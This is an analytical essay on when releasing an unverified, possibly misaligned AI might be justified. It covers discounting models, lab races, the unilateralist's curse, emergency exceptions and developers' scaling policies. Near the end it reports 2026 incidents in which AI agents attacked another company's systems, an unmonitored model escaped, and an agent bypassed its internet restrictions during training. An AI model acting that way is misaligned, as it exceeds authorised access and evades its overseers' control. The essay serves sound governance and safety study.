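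The best waiting time depends heavily on how much people care about the future. Discounting the future at 3% a year usually lengthens the wait. For an AI with an 80% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 612 years, so nobody alive today would live to see the launch. A critic commenting on Bostrom's LessWrong post modified the model to assume that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then by the formula this sacrifice extends the wait from about 9 years to 22 and halves the risk at launch, from 32% to 16%.

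### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work probably does not progress at a constant rate. Researchers who have the finished system can study it directly instead of guessing from its predecessors, and they may be able to use its abilities in their work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid gains just after the system is built, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now, and its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. Allowing for discounting, risk aversion and a better life after launch, the best pause is about four months if the initial risk is 5%, and about 16 months if it is 20% or 50%. A 16-month pause would cut a 50% risk to about 26%. Waiting another five years would cut it only to about 20%, which doesn't justify the delay. If the initial risk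 is 80% or more, the extra five years are worth waiting.

In another scenario, the system is five years away and the people deciding can also speed up its development. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, they should finish it as fast as possible, then pause for 16 months before launching it. This is what Bostrom means by "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Racing ahead, as that advice recommends, is dangerous if competition then prevents the developer from pausing. Bostrom writes that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months. A developer that raced ahead and then had to launch after four months would release the system that started at 50% risk when its risk was still about 35%. Häggström classes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent "given the present circumstances". Those circumstances matter because racing towards the rapid safety gains is worthwhile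 only if the developer can pause long enough to make them.

Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous as the system nears completion, perhaps because weaker AIs have made biological weapons easier to build. If this doubles the death rate, the best pause for a system with a 20% risk falls from 16 months to less than seven, and the pause for one with an 80% risk falls from more than six years to less than three. These pauses are still long for an emergency, and only a much larger danger would reduce them to days.

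How long to wait also depends on what the researchers find. In a further model, Bostrom adds safety tests, which a system with a 30% risk at the time of testing would fail 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and delay if it keeps failing. This is better than any date chosen in advance, but only if people are willing to act on bad results.

### Whether the launch would ever come

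A critic of Bostrom's paper worried that this kind of rule could postpone the launch forever. Suppose people run the calculation today and find that they should wait three years. If they repeat it a year later for the people alive then, whose life expectancy is the same, they may get the same answer, and so on every year.

Bostrom's formula avoids this flaw if safety work progresses as expected. The wait depends on the AI's present risk, and the risk at which to launch stays the same from year to year. For a system with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45%, and the formula gives 8.4 years.

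Researchers will postpone the launch indefinitely only if they keep expecting progress that never comes. If the risk is still 50% after several years of work, people who still assume a 10% annual improvement will keep delaying. They should use the progress they have measured instead. But the formula then gives an alarming result, because an AI that improves by only 1% a year is worth launching even at a 69% risk. People would release the 50% system at once because their safety research had failed. That is correct if ordinary death is the only alternative, but it is also a strong reason to look for other alternatives.

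Bostrom describes two psychological or political reasons why people might delay the launch indefinitely. They may decide to go ahead but balk each time, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. Or the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, so that each generation of leaders sensibly prefers to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but might not if a single developer or an international body controlled the launch.

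He also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. A premature pause might use up the public's willingness to accept one later. Computers might keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden afterwards. These dangers make k smaller than it first appears, since a year in which the most careful laboratory pauses while others continue does not provide a year's worth of safety.

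### Whether faster progress is safer

An argument from economics supports speed for a different reason. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) treats the yearly risk of catastrophe as depending on the level of technology. Some levels are dangerous, for instance when people can engineer diseases but cannot yet detect them quickly. The risk from such a stage accumulates over the time humanity spends in it. If a stage carries a risk of 1% a year and lasts 50 years, humanity has about a 39% chance of dying in it. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to about 22%.

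Stopping progress at a dangerous level is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then continues forever. A civilisation can survive indefinitely only if its yearly risk falls towards zero, so in this model there is hope only if later technology is much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The risk may first rise and then fall, as pollution has in some countries.

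They assume, however, that all technology speeds up together. Someone who brings engineered diseases forward by ten years and vaccines by only five lengthens the dangerous stage. They also distinguish the risk of living at a certain level of technology from the risk of getting there. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of killing everyone, running the experiments sooner doesn't make them safer.

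Releasing an unverified AI is an experiment of this second kind, and hurrying it may make it riskier by cutting tests short. The economists' argument therefore supports faster safety research more than an earlier release. In Binder's model, with a hazard of 0.1% a year and an AI whose risk is now 50%, doubling k from 10% to 20% shortens the wait from 39 years to 23 and raises the chance of survival from about 95% to 97%.

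### An AI held in reserve

People can also prepare for an emergency before they know one is coming. In the 2010 discussion about whether a misaligned AI is better than extinction, one participant suggested that anyone who knew how to build an AI nowhere near provably Friendly should build it and lock it in an "encrypted glass case". They would open the case only if doom was otherwise certain.

A reserve AI would already be built when an emergency arose, and its makers could test it in the years beforehand. It would also be a permanent danger, because someone might steal it, release it by mistake or release it in response to a false alarm. Suppose a real emergency arises once in a thousand years and the AI has a 10% chance of averting it. Keeping the AI then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving humanity each year. If an accidental release would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, the reserve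 is worth having only if the chance of such a release is below 1 in 9,000 a year. For an AI with a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of killing everyone, the limit is about 1 in 99,000. After the Hugging Face hack, nobody could claim to contain a powerful system that reliably.

The same participant saw that the plan could easily go wrong and preferred a weaker version. The builder would work out the whole design mentally, estimate how long the programming would take, and start only when doom was predictable. The estimate would have to allow for the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Waiting to write the program prevents its theft but also rules out testing it early, so this version gives up the main benefit of preparing in advance. A builder who needs even a month would also be too late to stop goo that arrives within days.

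People can test, store and practise with less dangerous tools, which avoids most of this difficulty. Shelters, stocks of medicine and telescopes that find comets earlier also give people more choices in an emergency, and opening a shelter because of a false alarm would not cause an existential catastrophe.

### What to build if control is unsolved

If people must release an AI before they know how to give it human values, they can still choose a different goal for it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed one such design, named "Hail Mary" after the long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game. The AI would try to do what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want it to do. Its builders would hope that some alien civilisations had built aligned AIs whose goals overlapped with human values.

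The AI would estimate what other superintelligences were likely to want without needing to contact them, and its estimates would improve as it became more intelligent. Bostrom considers this strange goal because it may be easier to define than "human flourishing", which nobody knows how to write as code. Superintelligences might be distinctive enough that a program could identify them in the AI's model of the world and work out their preferences.

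The proposal still requires precision, since the builders have to make the AI follow a goal they chose. It also depends on aliens who may not exist, or who may want nothing that helps us. If the builders have a 5% chance of installing the goal correctly, and there is a 20% chance that following it would save humanity, s is 1%, the same as in Nesov's example. That might still be better than any alternative in an emergency. But a Hail Mary is a plan for a team that has researched it for years and failed at every better option. A laboratory that had never studied the idea could not adopt it in the last week.

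### Narrower systems and limited tasks

A less exotic option is to rely on AI for less. To stop the goo, the AI's builders might use it only to design a countermeasure, which people would then check and build themselves. Or they might use a narrow system that can solve chemistry problems but cannot make plans about the world. One critic of Bostrom's paper objected that it compares building superintelligence with having no hope of becoming wiser or more capable, although people could gain a great deal from AI systems with little autonomy.

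Limits of this kind make success less likely but failure less harmful. Suppose releasing a powerful AI has a 4% chance of success, as in an earlier example. A narrow design tool might have a 90% chance of being safe enough and a 5% chance of finding an answer, and people might have a 50% chance of building that answer in time, which gives the tool about a 2.3% chance of success overall. The powerful AI has a better chance on its own, but if the narrow tool fails harmlessly, people can still release the AI. Trying the tool first and the AI second gives them about a 6.2% chance if the delay doesn't reduce the AI's chance of success. If the delay halves the AI's chance, the total is about 4.2%, still slightly more than releasing the AI at once.

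People should therefore usually try the options that don't rule out the others before releasing the AI, which does. The exception is when an early attempt would use up time the AI needs. If trying the tool left the AI no time, humanity's chance of survival would fall from 4% to 2.3%.

A limited task is also only as safe as people's ability to check its result. A misaligned AI that is only allowed to write a design can put something harmful in it. This matters little for a drug whose effects doctors already know how to test, but much more for a swarm of machines meant to outrun the goo, because nobody could understand the swarm in time and building it would amount to releasing the AI.

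### "Now or never"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky answers people who say humanity must gamble on superintelligence to save those now dying of age and disease. He argues that the choice is not between now and never, because people could take the time to do the job properly. In the meantime, he says, the sick have better options than an AI that would probably kill them along with everyone else.

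Yudkowsky names three alternatives. Medical research can continue without superintelligence, and gene therapy and cancer vaccines are already promising. Narrow AI can speed up that research. People who will die too soon to benefit can have their brains preserved, in the hope that later medicine will revive them. He argues that any AI able to make people immortal could almost certainly restore someone from a well-preserved brain, so people who would risk every life on Earth for their own immortality should sign up for preservation instead.

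Preserving people who die before the launch is a strong reply to the argument from ordinary death. Suppose preservation gave them a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch. Each year of delay would then deprive half as many people of their chance at a long life. If safety improved by 10% a year, the highest risk at which it made sense to launch immediately would fall from 19% to about 10%. Bostrom accepts that better preservation or longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He thinks present preservation methods may already be good enough, but notes that hardly anyone uses them and that longevity medicine has made slow progress. In his example, a treatment that was about to cut age-related decline by 90% could make it worth waiting 50 years.

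None of Yudkowsky's three alternatives would stop a comet or the goo. Cancer vaccines would not help people who are about to die of something else, and nobody would be left to revive anyone who had been preserved. In an emergency, anyone making this reply has to name remedies for that particular catastrophe, such as a nuclear explosive for the comet, heat or radiation for the goo, or quarantine for an engineered disease. Such a remedy is worth considering even if it is unlikely to work. If d is 99.9% and someone finds an overlooked plan with a 3% chance of working, d falls to about 97%, and releasing an AI with a 1% chance of working becomes the worse option.

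The safer plan must have a real chance of working, however. A commenter on Bostrom's paper, who disagreed with its conclusions, still thought it unfair to reject a desperate gamble in favour of a safer plan that clearly was not going to work. The reply that other options exist fails when every remaining plan is less likely to work than the AI and none would leave enough time to release the AI afterwards. Further testing must also no longer be worth the delay, either because the catastrophe could strike at any moment or because the AI needs all the remaining time. Goo in the next valley might meet these conditions, but a comet a year away rarely would.

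The reply is hardest to rebut when the threat is another developer's AI, because people are causing that catastrophe and could stop. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally close to building dangerous systems, both sides might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest computing centres were idle. A developer that says it must release its own unverified system first is claiming that no such agreement is possible, and it has a commercial reason to believe this. If it has never proposed one to its rival, it does not know that release is the only option.

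## Who decides, and whether a rule should forbid release

A developer can make the same argument for release when the catastrophe it fears is a rival's AI rather than grey goo. It would claim that the rival's system will cause the catastrophe, that its own system can prevent it, and that it must act before the rival finishes. Real organisations are more likely to face this version of the dilemma than any other, and the people deciding would often profit from release.

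### When the catastrophe is somebody else's AI

In the 2008 discussion of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Nesov told Shane Legg that acting before another danger arrives matters only if you can offer a better outcome. Legg replied that this might not be hard, because most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AI safety was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. He therefore preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He expected the first powerful AI to be the one that mattered, so a provably safe design would be no use if another AI had already killed everyone.

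Nesov doubted that a hurried project would have the better odds, because he thought the target was too small to hit without understanding it. He added that if a safety team convinced the leading project of the danger and was allowed to work on the design, that project would drop out of the race. Legg asked for a concrete case in which he would not want to make the first powerful AI safer. Nesov answered that there was nothing wrong with halting the AI's deployment and developing a safe one from its design, but that tinkering with it would not improve the odds unless the team solved the whole problem.

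Yudkowsky's advice was to "blank rivals out of your mind", because he thought people who worried about how much time they had would never see how hard the problem was. He also hoped that anyone able enough to build a powerful AI would understand the danger and slow down, as he had, though he admitted he was generalising from one case. Another commenter, William Quixote, objected that intelligent people can care less about risks to others, and that conscientious people may work for an institution that pushes them to be less cautious. The developers of 2026 fit this objection better than Yudkowsky's hope, since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about catastrophic risk and keep building more capable models.

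Much of the disagreement depends on q, the chance that the rival releases its AI before anyone has a safe one. Suppose the rival's AI would kill everyone with 99% probability. Then d is 0.99q. If q is 100%, a competing AI needs more than a 1% chance of success to be worth releasing. If q is 50%, it needs more than 50.5%. Legg began his argument with "If somebody is going to set off a super intelligent machine", which sets q at 100%.

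Releasing first helps only if the developer's AI prevents the rival's release. Otherwise, humanity has to survive both systems. If the developer's AI has a 10% chance of turning out well and the rival's has a 1% chance, and these are independent, the chance that both turn out well is 0.1%. Releasing the developer's AI would then cut humanity's chances from 1% to 0.1%. Success in this version of the dilemma therefore requires an AI that is benevolent and able to stop every other laboratory, which means giving an unverified system a great deal of power.

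In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the choice as a comparison of two risks. *Action risk* is the chance that a careful developer causes a catastrophe by going ahead with its own AI. *Inaction risk* is the chance that someone less careful causes one while the careful developer holds back. He likened the situation to a race through a minefield.

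Karnofsky's comparison is more complete than Yudkowsky's advice, since a rival's AI can kill people whether or not they are thinking about it. But the developer must estimate both risks, and it will probably make the same kind of mistake in each. It knows its own staff and precautions well, sees its rival's only from outside, and earns money if the comparison favours release. Carl Shulman, another participant in 2008, granted that cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless competitor is not always wrong, but he thought the argument fails when people use it in a biased way.

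### How fear of a race creates one

Suppose two laboratories each have a finished AI. Each gives its own system a 30% chance of turning out well and the other's a 10% chance, and each could raise its own chance to 80% with another year of work. If a laboratory waits, and the other releases within the year with probability q, humanity's chance of survival is

0.1q + 0.8(1 − q)

Assuming that a successful AI would stop the other one, releasing it at once gives humanity a 30% chance. Release is then better than waiting only if q is above about 71%. If q is 50%, waiting gives humanity a 45% chance.

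The two laboratories' opinions of each other cannot both be right. If each thought the other's AI was as good as its own, waiting would give 0.3q + 0.8(1 − q), which is never less than 30%. Neither would have any reason to release first for humanity's sake, even if it were certain the other was about to. Fear of the rival therefore justifies release only for a developer that also believes it is the safer of the two, and nearly every developer believes this about itself.

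Suppose both laboratories start with q at 60%, so both wait. One shortens its testing schedule as a precaution. The other notices, raises its estimate to 75% and prepares to release. The first laboratory takes those preparations as proof that it was right to worry. One of them soon releases an AI with a 30% chance of success, although both would have preferred to wait for an 80% chance. Similarly, the United States built an atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one, though the German project was never close to completion.

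Unlike a comet, a rival may speed up because a developer is preparing for it. The developer's own behaviour therefore affects d, so it cannot measure d as a fact about the outside world and then decide what to do. Reassuring a rival can also be worth more than improving the AI. In this example, lowering q from 75% to 60% raises the value of waiting from 27.5% to 38%, a larger gain than many months of hurried safety work would bring.

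A careful team may not need to build AI first. Kingreaper, replying to Legg two years later, pointed out that a team that completes a theory of safety might combine it with an AI someone else has finished. That only works if the leading team is willing to listen, which is another reason to keep talking to them.

### The unilateralist's curse

With more than two groups, somebody may release an AI by mistake even if nobody is racing. Suppose ten groups each have a system that they could release, and release is not in fact justified. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that it is, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

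1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises whenever any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. The most optimistic member then decides what happens, even if all the members are unselfish and their judgments are right on average. The larger the group, the further that member's estimate is likely to be from the truth. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

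In the model, each member sees the true value of the action plus a random error. If the harm equals one standard deviation of that error, a single member will mistake the action for a good idea about 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one of them acts is about half.

One of their historical cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have imported them, but hardly any wild rabbits lived there until Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought in a dozen or two in 1859. He reportedly thought a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

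Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up its bomb. In 1939 he had realised that uranium might support an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this started the British project. His reason for telling them was the one a developer would give for releasing its AI ahead of a rival.

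Their remedy is a *principle of conformity*. People in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, until the group acts about as often as it should. They can share their evidence and reasoning, or defer to the judgment of others. They can also correct their own judgment without communicating, as a sensible bidder does by asking what an item is probably worth if everybody else has bid less. A laboratory that wants to release its AI can likewise ask how good the idea is likely to be if nine others have considered it and declined.

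This correction can be large. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, a person acting alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people, the threshold for each rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, it rises to one standard deviation. A group facing the goo may not know who else has an AI, but it can guess how many others do and raise its threshold accordingly.

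The curse works in reverse if every group has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can block a resolution that the other four think is good for the world. The table compares several rules for ten groups, each with the same 5% chance of wrongly favouring release and an assumed 80% chance of recognising a real emergency.

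| Groups that must agree | Chance of release when it is unjustified | Chance of release in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| Two | 9% | Nearly 100% |
| Three | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| Six | About 3 in a million | 97% |
| All ten | Practically zero | 11% |

Requiring two more groups to agree removes nearly all the danger of a mistaken release and hardly reduces the chance of release in a real emergency. Giving every group a veto would probably be fatal, because it would block a release that was needed. These figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. If all ten read the same faulty instrument, or all stand to profit from release, their agreement is much weaker evidence that release is justified. The other nine groups should therefore have their own sensors and, preferably, not be selling an AI themselves.

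*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, argues that acting alone has often done good. It notes that they concede history does not clearly support their principle. Scientists and reformers have often ignored a hostile majority and turned out to be right, which is a good reason not to require permission for every experiment or pamphlet. But when such people were wrong, societies could learn from the failure and carry on, so a few great successes could outweigh many mistakes. After a wrongly released AI, there might be nobody left to benefit from later successes.

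### Rules against release

Agreement among groups helps less if they all share the same bias. Yudkowsky argued in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that a researcher who announces he is ready to write code wins attention and funding, while one who admits he is not ready loses status at once. Researchers throughout the field will therefore tend to overestimate their readiness. Yudkowsky also thought people who do not understand a danger cannot calculate how much harm their ignorance could do, so their calculations are least reliable when the danger is greatest.

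His answer was a rule: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." It requires certainty regardless of how likely the ground is to hold or what lies on the other side.

In "Ethical Injunctions", an essay he published a few weeks later, Yudkowsky defended rules of this kind more generally. He argued that people should not do certain things even when they have reasoned that doing them would be right. Exceptions may exist, but someone who seems to have found one has more probably made an error.

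Even a low rate of false alarms can make judging each case separately much worse than a flat prohibition. Suppose a developer considers an emergency release on 1,000 occasions, and only one is a real emergency. The developer always recognises the real one, but also sees an emergency in 5% of the others. It will then be convinced about 51 times and right once. If the AI has a 10% chance of turning out well, releasing it in the real emergency gives humanity a 10% chance of survival, but releasing it in any of the 50 false alarms carries a 90% chance of destroying a humanity that would have survived. In this example, judging each case separately beats a flat prohibition only if the developer's rate of false alarms is below about 1 in 9,000.

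Yudkowsky faced a harder test of this position in 2022, when he had come to believe that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. People asked him whether they should now try any clever scheme, since they would all die anyway if it failed. He told them not to, because he thought they were escaping an unpleasant reality for a more comfortable one where their plan made sense, and that people who do this once tend to do it again. Someone who makes five convenient assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being real.

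He also expected desperate schemes to do harm. Their inventors tend to dismiss every objection by saying that we are dead anyway, and the schemes use up people and money that might otherwise be available to take advantage of unexpected good luck. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because such luck came to people who still saw their situation clearly.

This answer is compatible with the release inequality. If d is 99.9%, humanity still has one chance in a thousand, and a scheme whose actual chance is one in ten thousand would cut that by 90%. Yudkowsky disputed only the scheme's chances. He proposed measuring success by humanity's odds of survival, with one point for each doubling. A release that actually raised humanity's chance from 0.1% to 1%, as in Nesov's example, would earn more than three points.

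### The emergency exception

Nesov's example is also the best objection to a rule without exceptions. Suppose the goo is real, nothing else can stop it, and the AI has a known 1% chance of success. If the laboratory keeps the rule, everyone dies, so someone who adopted the rule in order to survive no longer has a reason to obey it. A defender can reply that the rule was worth adopting because it prevents release during the many false alarms. That explains why people should have wanted the rule beforehand, but it gives them little reason to follow it when the alarm is true.

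If the rule includes an exception, for example one that allows release when catastrophe is at least 99.9% likely and no other remedy exists, anyone who wants to release an AI knows exactly what to claim. A company that is losing a race can describe its rival as an existential threat, and may come to believe it. Rivals can read the exception too, and if they expect the company to claim an emergency whenever it falls behind, they have more reason to hurry.

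A secret exception would avoid this only until somebody discovered it. In 2022 Yudkowsky made a similar objection to comforting lies about humanity's prospects. He argued that if well-meaning people lie whenever it seems useful, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer coordinate even with one another. A developer's promise not to release would do little to reassure its rivals if they suspected a secret exception.

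The law faces a related problem with torture, which some people would permit if only the suspect knew where a bomb was hidden. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that interrogators had no general authority to use physical force in such a case, but that an interrogator who did so might plead necessity at a later trial. The act stays forbidden, and anyone who commits it has to be sure enough to risk prison. This approach works less well for releasing an AI, because there is no trial after a failed release, and the threat of prison will not deter someone who sincerely believes that everyone is about to die.

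Physical controls do not depend on the fear of punishment. Armed forces do not let a single officer launch a nuclear missile, however sincere the officer may be. An AI could similarly need the consent of three of ten independent keyholders to act outside its laboratory. By the figures in the table above, this would block nearly every mistaken release and hardly any justified one. The keyholders would have to see the evidence quickly, and some of them should have nothing to gain from the AI's success. A developer could publish this arrangement without revealing what claim would secure release, because any claim would still have to convince keyholders who could check it with their own instruments.

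### What developers have written

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) included an emergency exception. The policy divided AI models into safety levels, each with required precautions. Anthropic committed to pause development whenever its models became more capable than its precautions could handle, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

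The exception covered a "situation of extreme emergency", such as one where AI would help to stop a clearly bad actor, perhaps a rogue state, whose reckless AI development was otherwise likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic could then envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

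Anthropic's provision covers part of the argument for release. It requires an imminent catastrophe and an AI that can help, but "likely" is a much lower standard than the 99% needed to justify releasing a system with a 1% chance of success. Anthropic did not require that every other remedy had failed, or limit how dangerous its own AI could be. Consulting a government is also a weaker requirement than obtaining its consent. However, a developer could loosen precautions without releasing an unverified AI, and the duty to make a public case would discourage some false claims.

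Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could not use ordinary competition to justify having a dangerous model. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom.

Later policies took more account of what rivals might do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But under the policy, the company might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. If the company did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

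The second version of OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), contains a similar provision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change does not raise overall risk. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the danger had really changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

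Whether a second dangerous model raises the overall risk depends on the kind of danger. If criminals can already use one company's model to design a weapon, another model with the same ability may add little risk. Misaligned AI is different, because each new system is another chance of catastrophe. If two unverified AIs each have an independent 10% chance of killing everyone, the combined risk is 19%. OpenAI's condition, taken literally, would therefore rule out releasing an unverified AI in response to a rival's misaligned one, unless the second AI was likely to stop the first.

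### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with a new version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to those industry-wide measures alone.

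The reason is close to Legg's 2008 argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 edition) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

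The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little to reduce the danger if several others are close behind. But every company can make the same argument about the rest, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. The argument also assumes that the careful company is more careful than the others, and Anthropic has to judge that about itself.

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. These apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over its researchers' work or dramatically speed up AI progress.

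| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant |
| All its competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

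The dilemma is hardest when the race is close and some competitors are careless, but neither commitment to delay applies then. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations the table does not cover, but that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The older promise may have been weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post from before the rewrite, complains that the company's presentation of its policy misled people who worry about AI safety. It argues that the policy did not strictly require a pause, and that Anthropic was unlikely to wait for sufficient safeguards before continuing. If that was right, the rewrite brought the text closer to what the company would have done anyway. A weak promise can still matter, because rivals and regulators respond to it. GovAI notes that policies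 like this one became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

A rule that a company writes for itself is also weak because the company can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a say in who sits on the board. The company may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, and it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the later changes were modest, and some gave outsiders more power to review the company's work. But a rule that the company can change so quickly offers little protection if the company becomes convinced that there is an emergency.

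Anthropic seems to agree that developers should not make the final decision. It recommends that third parties oversee all leading developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether those arguments are good enough. Different countries would apply similar standards, so that none gained by being lax. Such a body could also hold some of the keys in an emergency.

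### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its own work while its competitors carried on. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company did so because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework.

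Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for deployment. Many research projects involving Astra or cyberattacks also had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since required close monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power, and is rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

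A second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

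These decisions are evidence against the claim that no developer can risk stopping. OpenAI gave up weeks of work and a product launch in a close race. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its tests, roughly as Yudkowsky's rule requires. But the pauses were short, and the first came only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers.

Decisions to shelve a finished model matter most for how rivals estimate q. A developer that has watched a competitor shelve one has less reason to assume that the competitor will release whatever it builds. In the example of the two laboratories, lowering that estimate from 75% to 60% made waiting the better choice for both. But OpenAI could resume its work whenever it was satisfied with its own safeguards, so its rivals are reassured only as long as they trust its judgment. OpenAI also did not have to choose between shelving GPT-6.1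 Astra and letting humanity die, and no developer has yet had to apply an emergency clause to that choice.
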